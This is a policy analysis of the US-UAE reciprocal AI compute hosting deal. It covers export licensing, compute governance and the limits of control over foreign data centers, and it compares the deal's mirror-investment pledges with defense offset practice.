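# Reciprocal compute hosting deals as a means of governing AI safety

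## What these deals are and what control would mean

A reciprocal compute hosting deal is an agreement that lets a country host advanced AI chips in return for commitments to the country that supplies them. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. The host, which may be a state or its national AI company, typically promises to invest in the supplier state's data centers, accept rules on who operates and guards the site, and keep certain users out. The supplier is usually the United States, because its export law governs the most advanced chips. Interest in these deals goes beyond trade because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building them, takes a great deal of compute. A government that sets terms on the chips might therefore also gain some say over how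 developers build and release the models.

### The May 2025 agreement

The standard case is the agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Its centerpiece was a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42, the UAE's national AI company, would build on ten square miles, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase. According to *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), American companies would operate the data centers and sell cloud services from them across the region. The department reserved the computing capacity for US "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, and for approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to verify who is renting its machines.

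In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States that are "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This commitment, the mirror investment, was part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge that the UAE had made in March, two months before the chip agreement. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, in which parties excluded by the rules obtain chips or the use of them.

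A shorter announcement, the Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, added that the campus would meet "robust US security standards", that the United States would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there, and that a joint working group would start within 30 days to carry out the agreement and assess progress. None of these announcements gave a number of chips, a schedule of inspections or a penalty for breach. *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (MEED, 2025) noted that earlier press reports had mentioned as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia processors a year. The day after the announcements, Carnegie Endowment analysts Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that many details would probably stay undisclosed.

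The project and its design have since changed. In *Statement on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners and said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* (UAE Embassy) now gives the first stage as 500 megawatts and reports that the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026. The embassy is an interested party, but a delivery is easy to check. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the campus as a target. In September the UAE was revising the whole plan, according to six people cited in a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The single campus would become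 a network of smaller sites, some underground, though Stan (2026) notes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

Trading a strategic good for a side commitment has a long precedent in the arms trade. A defense offset is an arms seller's promise to invest, buy goods or transfer technology in the buyer's country, and governments have spent decades negotiating, counting and enforcing such promises. In an arms sale the buyer extracts the commitment from the seller, whereas in a compute deal the seller's government extracts it from the buyer. The UAE has been in both positions. The White House's list of deals from that day in Abu Dhabi includes a minerals project between the American arms maker RTX and the Tawazun Council, the Emirati body that runs the country's offset program.

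### Clusters, megawatts and licenses

An AI chip does many simple calculations in parallel. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers connect thousands of chips with fast networking into a single system called a cluster. Clusters train new models or run finished ones for customers, and the same building can often do either. Most AI compute goes to running models. The Commerce Department promoted Abu Dhabi for this use, saying it could quickly serve the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 kilometers.

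Builders give the size of a cluster in megawatts because chips change with every generation, while the power supply limits how many can run at once. A system of eight Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 20,000 therefore needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. At the same rate, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could power at most about 780,000 H100s, and all five gigawatts about 3.9 million. Newer chips each draw more power and do more computing with it, so these figures show only the rough scale. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

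Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged in May 2025 that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk if the aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. Their example at this scale was Humain, a new state-backed Saudi AI company whose deal began with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. They judged that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put a Gulf company on course for frontier-scale data centers, and that a million held by one company by 2027 could form the largest training cluster in the world.

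None of these chips may be exported to the Gulf without American permission. An export license is a government's permission for a particular export, and it can carry binding conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licenses for AI chips. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination and the user. BIS changed the requirements for the UAE in July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced AI chips bound for the UAE still generally need a license, but the rule exempts them when every recipient and end user is an Emirati government agency or a company on an approved list. The list consists of eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its cloud business Core42. The approval of the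 two Emirati companies lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they must have become US companies or apply again.

The rule also favors MGX, an investor rather than a builder like G42. BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications that involve MGX. The news report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) describes MGX as a state-backed investment firm that paid for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family.

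### Why anyone thinks compute is a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of the argument that governments can govern AI through its hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published or stolen them, copies cost almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to govern.

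Compute is detectable, since a large cluster needs a building the size of several football fields, heavy cooling and a power connection that requires approval. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Very few firms can produce it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center processors when the paper appeared.

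The paper concludes that a government could use these properties to see who is developing what, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against reckless development. It also lists limits: better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer chips, some dangerous models need little compute, and training spread over many sites would be harder to detect.

A more important consequence for hosting deals, which the paper does not draw out, is that the four properties do not all favor the same party. Concentrated supply gives the supplier state power before the chips ship, but excludability then gives power to whoever holds them, and in a hosting deal they are in another country. The operator of the building can shut the chips off, and the host state can send police to the operator. The supplier state can do neither directly, but it can withhold future shipments.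 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to cut off future licenses Washington's strongest tool, since AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing.

### A test of control

Suppose a developer at the Abu Dhabi campus starts training a model that American officials think is too dangerous to build. Whether anyone can control the outcome depends on four requirements, all of which must be met.

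Somebody must first have sight of what the chips are doing. This is a good deal more than knowing where they are. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, dismissed fears of smuggling in July 2025 by saying that an inspector could visit a data center and "count the racks", as The National (2025) reported. Counting racks is a reasonable check on theft. It tells the inspector nothing about the training run, and Sastry and colleagues make the same point about satellite images: finding a data center does not identify the models inside it. For that, the owner has to monitor the workloads and report on them. (G42 is piloting a system meant to give American partners a live view of this sort.)

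Someone must also have the power to forbid the run under a law, license condition or contract that covers it. A license is a natural place for such a condition, but the July 2026 rule removed the individual license for approved companies. BIS can still define the scope of an approval, and its separate rules on prohibited end uses and end users still apply.

A government that can forbid a training run may still be unable to stop it. An order from Washington works only if it reaches someone who can disconnect the machines and that person obeys. Refusing the next shipment of chips may hurt the host badly, but only a year or two later, when the model already exists.

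The last requirement is the will to act. This is the hardest to judge from documents, but they do show what a government would be giving up. BIS justified its July rule by citing the UAE's help in the recent military operation against Iran, its trade with the United States, and Emirati investment there that the agency valued at more than $1 trillion. Each of these is also a reason to overlook a breach. American cloud companies with machines in Abu Dhabi would also lose from a shutdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked the provision on MGX and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. Even without a corrupt motive, a government is less likely to impose a penalty the more it would lose by doing so.

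### Security conditions and safety conditions

A condition can pass all four parts of this test without affecting how developers build frontier AI. A security condition, for example, protects chips and models from theft and from use by excluded users. A safety condition governs how developers test, train or release dangerous models. It might require a developer to check whether a model can help build biological weapons before anyone outside the company can use it.

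The published terms of May 2025 are almost entirely about security, and so is the language officials have used since. When the two governments' working group met in March 2026, the State Department promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The closest thing to a safety term is in a private deal, Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42 of April 2024. The UAE Embassy lists "responsible AI" among the subjects of the partnership's assurance agreement, along with cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, but doesn't explain what the phrase requires.

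The two kinds partly overlap. Guarding a dangerous model against theft also keeps it from people who would misuse it, and a monitoring system built to catch excluded users might later help enforce a limit on training. But an approved American company could train a hazardous model for permitted customers at a fully secure site without breaking any security condition.

### Whom a condition can bind

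Control also depends on whether the obligations fall on the host state or on its AI developer. The host state can bind itself by agreement, as the UAE did when it promised to align its regulations, and if it breaks its promise, the supplier can apply diplomatic pressure or send fewer chips. The developer is easier to influence. G42 needs American approval to keep buying chips, and if that approval has an expiry date, BIS can make requests at each renewal.

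A US company that rents space at the campus is in a different position because it is subject to American law wherever its machines are. Congress could require OpenAI to do testing without a hosting deal, and a deal with no testing requirement would leave OpenAI as free in Abu Dhabi as it is in Texas. This matters because the May 2025 terms reserve the campus largely for US companies like OpenAI.

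The remaining party is the third-country customer, such as a firm in India or Kenya that rents computing time over the network. It has signed nothing with either government, so its only obligations under the deal come through its contract with the cloud provider. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that US companies have limited visibility into how their customers use their chips. A condition on such a customer works only if the provider notices a breach and is willing to drop a paying customer.

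## How defense offsets are negotiated and counted

In a defense offset, the buying government decides what counts towards the seller's promises. In one example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements Related to Sales* (2026), a company selling a fleet of military aircraft agrees to train plant managers in the buyer's country. The bureau, which collects the American data on offsets and also licenses AI chips, notes that such extras distort the true price of the aircraft.

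*Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025) reports that about 80 countries require defense offsets by law or official policy and as many as 50 more expect them informally. Estimates put offsets at 30 to 40 percent of the value of the world arms trade.

### From the contract to the credit

A buyer's offset policy usually sets a threshold, the contract value above which the seller must provide offsets. Past thresholds have ranged from $1 million in Brazil to $305 million in India. A low threshold covers more purchases but takes more work to administer. *Defense offsets and political leverage* (Spindel, 2024) describes how India began at $45 million, struggled to manage and monitor the resulting projects, and raised the threshold in 2016.

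On contracts above the threshold, the seller takes on an obligation typically worth 30 to 100 percent of the contract's value. Some buyers ask for much more. American sales to Austria from 1993 to 2005 carried obligations averaging 174 percent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2007).

The seller can meet the obligation with direct or indirect offsets. A direct offset contributes to the weapon itself. South Korea, for instance, made engines for the Lynx helicopter and sold them to its manufacturer, AgustaWestland, which used them in helicopters for South Korea and other customers. An indirect offset is unrelated to the weapon. Hobbs's examples include training a buyer's astronauts as part of a fighter deal and building a shrimp farm as part of a radar deal. India, Malaysia, Oman and South Africa also count defense projects unrelated to the weapon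 as direct offsets.

Companies may propose offset projects before or after signing the main contract. When several companies offer similar aircraft, the offset package can determine who wins. Bidders therefore recruit local firms for future projects, and those firms lobby their government on the foreign bidder's behalf.

The winner carries out the projects over several years and claims credit for each transaction. Under the simplest rule, a dollar of work given to a local firm earns a dollar of credit. A buyer that prefers some projects to others can apply a multiplier, which is multiplied by a transaction's real value to give its credited value. Documented multipliers range from 0.1 in Norway, a value that discourages a project, to 20 in Finland. A company that earns more credit than it owes can sometimes bank the surplus for its next contract. Some buyers also let it sell the surplus to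 another foreign company, which can use the credits to meet part or all of its own obligation without starting a new project.

The agreement sets a deadline, usually with penalties for missing it. American firms took almost seven years on average to fulfill an agreement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### A worked example

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) illustrates the multiplier with a small sale. An American company sells $1 million of defense systems to a government that demands offsets of 120 percent, so it owes $1.2 million. The government is keen on a particular technology and offers a multiplier of six to any seller who provides it. The company transfers technology with a real value of $200,000 and earns this much credit:

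$200,000 × 6 = $1,200,000

The multiplier lets the company meet its whole obligation with a contribution worth 20 percent of the contract, while the government can announce an offset worth 120 percent. Without the multiplier, the company would have had to provide another $1 million. "There is nothing more misleading than offset percentages," Charles Wessner told the House Armed Services Committee in testimony that Hobbs quotes.

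The million-dollar gap between the credit and the real value isn't necessarily a loss to the buyer. A government that can't get the technology elsewhere may value it at far more than $200,000. But such technology rarely has a market price that outsiders can check, so a high multiplier may reflect a real priority or may just make a weak package look large. To tell which, an outsider would need at least the multiplier and the real value, and neither can be worked out from the headline percentage.

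### Why Washington leaves the bargaining to companies

Under a 1992 law, no US agency may "encourage, enter directly into, or commit" American firms to an offset. The government's official view is that offsets are inefficient and distort trade. They can also move American work abroad and strengthen foreign competitors. Hobbs writes that technology transferred to Brazil through offsets helped improve the targeting of Iraqi Scud missiles.

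Congress nevertheless chose not to ban offsets, because American arms makers would then lose sales to foreign rivals. The law leaves each company to decide what to offer, and at least some companies prefer this. Lockheed wrote to the Commerce Department in 1990 that direct government involvement should stay at "a strict minimum". Pentagon rules let contractors recover offset costs under certain conditions in foreign military sales, in which the US government buys weapons on a foreign government's behalf (Irwin, Jeydel and Sylvain, 2015). The foreign government pays for the sale, including any offset costs the contractor recovers.

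The same law allows the president to make exceptions, but the bureau's annual reports omit this clause when they summarize the policy. Hobbs looks for cases in which Washington did encourage offsets and examines the UAE, Poland and India, but the evidence is uneven. The UAE negotiated offsets on Lockheed Martin F-16 fighters in the late 1990s, and Hobbs grades the evidence for that case as "straw-in-the-wind", the weakest category in the method Hobbs uses to test explanations.

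Buyers can extract these terms because arms makers compete. Demand for advanced weapons fell after the Cold War, which left the industry with too much capacity and gave importers more bargaining power. In 2019, for example, Turkey bought the Russian S-400 air defense system. According to Spindel, Turkey explained that suppliers outside NATO were more willing to share technology.

Buyers of advanced AI chips had much less choice in 2025 than buyers of fighter jets, so the US government could demand investment from them, and it negotiated the terms itself. If a Gulf government could buy comparable chips elsewhere, it could start asking for concessions, as it does when it buys fighter jets.

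### What American companies have promised and delivered

American companies must report offset agreements worth more than $5 million and every transaction for which they claim at least $250,000 in credit. The bureau publishes totals but keeps each company's figures confidential unless the company agrees to release them. Outsiders can therefore follow the trade as a whole but can't check whether a company kept a particular promise.

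The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016) has the yearly figures from 1993 to 2015. Added up over two periods, they come to the following, in billions of dollars without adjustment for inflation:

| | 1993–2005 | 2006–2015 | Whole period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Export contracts with offsets | 79.7 | 101.0 | 180.7 |
| New offset obligations | 56.8 | 54.1 | 110.9 |
| Obligations as share of contracts | 71% | 54% | 61% |
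| Real value of transactions | 37.3 | 38.3 | 75.6 |
| Credited value of transactions | 43.7 | 45.1 | 88.8 |

Over the whole period, credits exceeded real value by about 18 percent, so the sixfold multiplier in the worked example is far from typical. The gap reached 45 percent in 2008 but was 5 percent in 2015, when only 43 of 651 transactions had a multiplier above one. Companies carry out projects years after signing the agreements, so the $22 billion difference between obligations and credits doesn't mean that they defaulted on that amount. Some of the early transactions also fulfilled agreements from before 1993.

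From 1993 to 2005, buyers applied multipliers, which give a project extra credit, to 39 percent of overseas investments and 40 percent of training projects, but to fewer than 9 percent of ordinary purchases and subcontracts. An Emirati promise to build data centers in America is also an overseas investment, so the rules for valuing it matter more than they would for an order of goods.

Spindel gives more recent totals from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 report. American contractors took on only $1.41 billion in new offset obligations in 2021, a low total that Spindel attributes to the pandemic, but these obligations averaged 72 percent of contract value. The companies also fulfilled $8.73 billion of older obligations that year. Between 2000 and 2021 they agreed to $111.4 billion in obligations, which averaged 64 percent of contract value. The latest annual report listed on the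 bureau's *Offsets in Defense Trade* page is from May 2024, although companies still had to file their 2025 data by June 2026.

These totals are probably too low. Only 22 companies reported for 2015, and Irwin and colleagues cite observers who say private studies suggest that the official figures significantly understate the trade. The companies also supply the "real" values themselves.

### The Gulf states as buyers

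Saudi Arabia and the UAE have run offset programs for decades, and Irwin and colleagues call the two countries' requirements "significant and sophisticated". The Tawazun Council now runs the Emirati program, which began in the early 1990s as the UAE Offsets Group. Traditionally, a seller with a defense contract above $10 million had to set up joint ventures whose profits would equal 60 percent of the contract's value, usually within seven years.

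Counting profits is stricter than counting money spent, because a venture that never makes a profit earns the seller no offset credit, however much the seller invests. It also rewards projects that can survive commercially after the obligation ends. One project from the program, Dolphin, pipes natural gas from Qatar to the UAE.

Saudi Arabia first negotiated offsets in the mid-1980s, for an air defense command system called Peace Shield. Its General Authority for Military Industries now negotiates what it calls industrial participation, and the kingdom aims to spend half of its military equipment budget at home by 2030. The emphasis has moved from general investment towards making and maintaining weapons locally.

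Middle Eastern buyers have generally asked for smaller offsets than European ones. In the bureau's data for 1993 to 2005, obligations to European countries averaged 97 percent of contract value, while two-thirds of agreements with countries outside Europe required 50 percent or less. Buyers in the Middle East and Africa gave no multiplier in 88 percent of transactions. Emirati officials thus have long experience deciding which investments deserve credit, and they know how sellers can benefit from loosely written rules.

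### Why states ask for offsets

According to Hobbs, a government would in many cases pay less if it bought the weapons and the offset projects separately. Economists have therefore long wondered why governments keep asking for offsets.

Governments usually say they demand offsets to develop their industry. If they are going to spend billions abroad anyway, they want factories, skills and technology in return. This has sometimes worked. Hobbs credits offsets with helping Embraer of Brazil and Alenia Aermacchi of Italy become serious competitors in the aircraft market. Britain used offsets to attract foreign arms makers, then dropped its formal policy in 2012 because companies such as Boeing and Airbus already had work there and would have found it expensive to leave.

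Malaysia's results look much weaker. It demanded offsets of 100 percent on contracts above $15.8 million and accumulated $6.72 billion in obligations between 2010 and 2020, for projects ranging from green technology to doctoral places. Spindel concludes that the country gained short-term investment but little lasting industrial strength, citing a finding that nearly 40 percent of the firms receiving offsets still relied on foreign technology and parts. However, that finding comes from a 2009 article by Balakrishnan and Matthews, two years before Malaysia adopted its formal policy, so it is good evidence about the earlier projects but of little use in judging later ones.

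The successful countries could all build complicated machines already. Offsets may have helped them, but sellers also had good commercial reasons to work with them, and it is hard to tell how much of the work would have come without an obligation.

Another possible explanation is domestic politics. Offsets let a minister who spends heavily on foreign weapons point to local jobs, and subsidize favored industries without asking voters to approve a subsidy. This would explain why offsets survive poor economic results, since politicians benefit as soon as a deal is announced. But if governments mainly wanted an impressive number to announce, they would probably use multipliers freely, and the American data show that most don't. The data can't settle the question, because a new factory helps a politician whether or not it was worth the money.

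Spindel proposes a third motive, political influence. A country that makes an essential part of a weapon becomes hard to replace, so its suppliers and customers must take its wishes into account. Direct offsets can create this mutual dependence, but indirect offsets tend to make the dependence more one-sided, because the buyer comes to rely on the seller for something besides weapons.

The clearest case of such influence came after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, when Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Britain wanted to keep selling Eurofighter jets to the kingdom but couldn't complete the sales without German components. This shows that a supplier of parts can block a partner's exports. It is weaker evidence about offsets, because Germany got its share of the work as a founding partner in the aircraft rather than by bargaining as a customer.

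India has tried to reach a similar position through its purchases, with little success so far. It was the world's largest arms importer in 2019–2023 but wasn't among the top 25 exporters. Lockheed Martin once offered to make F-16s there and, according to Spindel, to let India veto sales to countries including Pakistan. The two sides disagreed about technology transfer and about whether Indian factories could do the work. By March 2023 the plan had shrunk to a memorandum of understanding with the Indian company Tata for 29 sets of fighter wings.

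## What mirror investments deliver

The UAE's mirror investment works like an offset with the roles reversed, so it raises the same practical problems. Someone has to decide which projects earn credit and at what rate, set a deadline, and check the result.

### The matching clause

Under the White House version of the promise, the UAE can "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers that match its own in size and power. The U.S. Department of Commerce was vaguer. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of "major investment" in chips and data centers in both countries, and the department said G42 and its partners would invest in AI infrastructure "globally, including in the US". In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) described the promise as a commitment to "make matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure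 buildout". Neither government has published a ratio, a schedule, a penalty or the name of an auditor.

The three verbs cover very different activities. A company that builds a data center adds capacity, but a fund can "invest in" one by buying shares from an earlier owner, which adds no capacity. Suppose an Emirati fund buys a tenth of an American company that runs 1 gigawatt of data centers. The fund might claim credit for 100 megawatts or for the whole gigawatt, which is ten times as much.

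It is also unclear which Emirati data centers the UAE has to match. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary plan to allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the country, 400,000 of them for American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle. If the clause covers every data center in the country, the UAE could owe five times as much as it would for G42's alone.

Asianet Newsable's *Howard Lutnick Pushes Back on Nvidia's Multi-Billion-Dollar UAE AI Chip Deal* describes a different measure, under which the UAE has to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spends on chips. A data center also needs land, buildings, power and cooling, so a dollar-for-dollar match would pay for less capacity in America than the chips provide in Abu Dhabi. The reported ratio also doesn't limit the investment to data centers.

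### Four figures for Emirati investment

Officials more often cite a larger sum for Emirati investment in general. Four such sums are in circulation:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $35 billion | Direct investment held in the United States in 2023 |
| Over $1 trillion | Investments held in the United States in February 2026 |
| $1.4 trillion | Investment promised over ten years |
| Over $100 billion | Investments, purchases and other deals announced from May 2025 to May 2026 |

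The first and third figures come from the White House. The trillion figure comes from the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* (2026). The last comes from *Delivering on Promises* (2026) by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade group that helped organize the business meeting during President Trump's visit.

The $1 trillion covers assets that Emirati investors already own, while the $1.4 trillion is future spending. The embassy put both in one sentence, which makes it easy to mistake the first for progress towards the second. BIS added to the confusion in its July 2026 Federal Register rule by calling the $1 trillion "foreign direct investment", which in official statistics means stakes of at least 10 percent in a business. The White House counted only $35 billion of Emirati direct investment for 2023. Direct investment is unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold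 in under three years, so BIS probably mislabelled a figure for all Emirati holdings, including small shareholdings and bonds. The UAE was still promoting the $1 trillion at a New York forum in November (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*).

The $1.4 trillion pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output, which Fortune (2025) put at roughly $540 billion. A country with large sovereign wealth funds could invest that much, especially if a fund can sell one American asset, buy another and count the purchase toward the pledge. The pledge may also include ordinary purchases of goods and services, since Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) calls it a framework for "investments and procurement".

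Building matching data centers in the US would take only a small part of the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. Chavez estimates that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could cost about $14.4 billion. Even at three times that price per gigawatt, an American copy of the full 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $216 billion, or 15 percent of the pledge. The UAE could therefore spend the full amount without building any matching data centers.

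The Business Council's $100 billion total is the closest thing to a public account of what has happened so far, but it is loose. The council doesn't say which items make up the total. Its list of deals includes three orders for Boeing aircraft worth $65.5 billion in all, a Disney theme park in Abu Dhabi, and a $100 million purchase of digital tokens from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. It also includes Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the UAE, which goes in the opposite direction.

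Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. In February 2026 the ambassador described the investments as "right on track", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises*. By June, a press release on UAE Preferred, a site that the embassy runs, described the UAE as "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets" (*UAE investments deliver across key US sectors*, 2026). The ambassador repeated the claim in October in a letter that put Emirati spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes (2026) noted that the letter gave no targets and didn't show how the projects it listed added up to that sum.

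If the investment had been spread evenly, the first-year target would have been $140 billion, which is more than the Business Council's minimum figure even when that figure includes the aircraft. The claim could still be true if the target was lower, or if the UAE counts deals that the council left out. Without the target, nobody outside the two governments can check the claim.

### Licenses held back for investment

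BIS was slow to issue chip export licenses in the months after the May 2025 agreement. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its American investments before he approved the exports. The story also mentioned security concerns about the UAE's ties with China, so the unfinished investments may not have been the only cause of the delay.

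BIS then approved the sale of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers, including Oracle, for projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Arabian Business, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reported that the approval followed "concrete plans" by the UAE to invest a reciprocal amount. G42 had to wait until 19 November, when Commerce authorized it and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

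The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and doesn't mention investment. But in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador welcomed the decision and then listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip manufacturing. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that Commerce reportedly authorized the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its pledges. Most of this evidence seems to come from unnamed people who spoke to two news organizations, but their accounts agree with each other and with the order of events.

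The licenses were small compared with what the companies wanted. According to Just Security, 35,000 chips are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 over three years. Deliveries were also slow. Humain received some chips in December 2025, and the UAE confirmed its first batch in May 2026 without giving a number. Just Security reported that G42 received only this batch before the July rule change, while the Business Council refers to the "first few shipments of a significant number". On either account, G42 had far fewer chips a year after the agreement than one would have expected from the headlines.

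These delays are the best evidence that the supplier state has real power over a host. While the UAE was waiting for chips, Lutnick could reportedly get it to firm up its investment plans. He could presumably have used the same pressure to ask for inspections or safety tests. But firmer plans don't guarantee spending, and BIS can no longer hold up each new order until the money arrives, because it has since dropped the individual license requirement for G42 and other approved companies.

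Saudi Arabia, a rough comparison, had pledged $600 billion as of May 2025, less than half of the UAE's $1.4 trillion. The White House's total of "over $2 trillion" for the Gulf combines the Saudi pledge with $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $200 billion of new Emirati deals, and apparently leaves out the UAE's $1.4 trillion. Chavez found in October 2025 that Saudi Arabia had no public agreement with Washington comparable to the UAE's. Both Saudi projects in that study are in the kingdom. One is a joint investment of more than $5 billion by Amazon and Humain, and the other is a set of data centers that Humain will run with Nvidia chips.

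Humain nevertheless received the same allowance as G42 on the same day, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States (Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, 2025). If investment had determined the number of chips, the two allowances would probably have differed. It seems more likely that the United States chose their size to treat two rival partners alike, although investment may still have affected the timing.

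### Which American data centers count

Emirati money has reached American data centers, but it is hard to tell how much of it came because of the deal. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, planned to put about $7 billion into Stargate, the $500 billion American data center project, according to *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026). MGX made those plans in January 2025, two months before the $1.4 trillion pledge and four months before the chip agreement. The UAE might count the money towards its obligation, but the agreement can't have caused the original decision.

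The largest transaction is the purchase of Aligned Data Centers by a consortium led by the American investment firm BlackRock. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment* (2026) names MGX as a member and values the deal at $40 billion. The purchase came after the May agreement, but MGX had already joined BlackRock and Microsoft in 2024 in a venture to raise $30 billion, mostly for American infrastructure. The $40 billion, of which MGX paid only part, also mostly reflects the value of a business that already existed. The new owners may well expand it, and that expansion would deserve some credit.

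Mubadala Capital, part of another Abu Dhabi fund, co-led a $1.375 billion funding round for Crusoe, an American data center start-up, after the agreement. This is a stronger example of a mirror investment because money from a funding round can pay for construction. But the round tripled Crusoe's valuation to more than $10 billion, which suggests that the company could have found other investors.

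The work of Core42, G42's cloud business, may match the clause's wording most closely, because here an Emirati company is itself installing machines in American buildings. Core42 has installed clusters of chips from the American company Cerebras in four states and recently opened a cluster with Nvidia and AMD chips in Buffalo, New York. But some of this work continues earlier projects, and the Business Council gives no megawatts or costs to compare with those of the campus in Abu Dhabi.

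The Iran war makes additionality even harder to show. An analysis in Just Security assumed a six-month construction delay in the UAE, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5 percent of capital spending. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. An Emirati fund looking for the best return would then have reason to build in the United States even without an obligation. The UAE's promise to invest there would be easier to keep, but it would add less to the investment the United States would have received anyway.

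The published terms also don't rule out double counting. The UAE could in principle count the Buffalo cluster toward the matching clause, the reported dollar-for-dollar ratio and the $1.4 trillion pledge. Something similar has happened with an aluminum smelter in Oklahoma, which the White House listed in May 2025 among new deals that "build on" the pledge. A year later, the UAE presented the smelter as progress under the pledge, while its Emirati owner was still "advancing plans" to build it.

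The size of the obligation also depends on how much the UAE builds at home. In May 2026, G42 was close to finishing its first 200 megawatts. If only completed data centers count, the UAE owed the United States roughly that much at the time, plus whatever else it has to match outside the campus. It would owe 5 gigawatts only if it built all 5 gigawatts at home, which looks less certain now that the government is revising its plans. Under the ten-year pledge, the UAE could also delay most of its spending until after the first chips have worn out.

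In a defense offset, an agency of the buying country awards the credit, and it has some reason to be strict because its country is supposed to benefit. Lutnick has the equivalent role here. In June 2026, he reviewed a progress report with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official who had worked with him to set up the economic framework. Both men had reason to want a success. Neither government published the report, whereas BIS publishes yearly totals for American arms makers' offsets.

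### What the money does for control

Mirror investment could help with control by putting more compute under American law. If a developer trains a dangerous model in Buffalo rather than Abu Dhabi, an American court can order the people running the machines to stop, and police can enforce the order. The court would still need a law that forbids the training, which an investment agreement doesn't supply. In the meantime, the money helps developers train larger models sooner.

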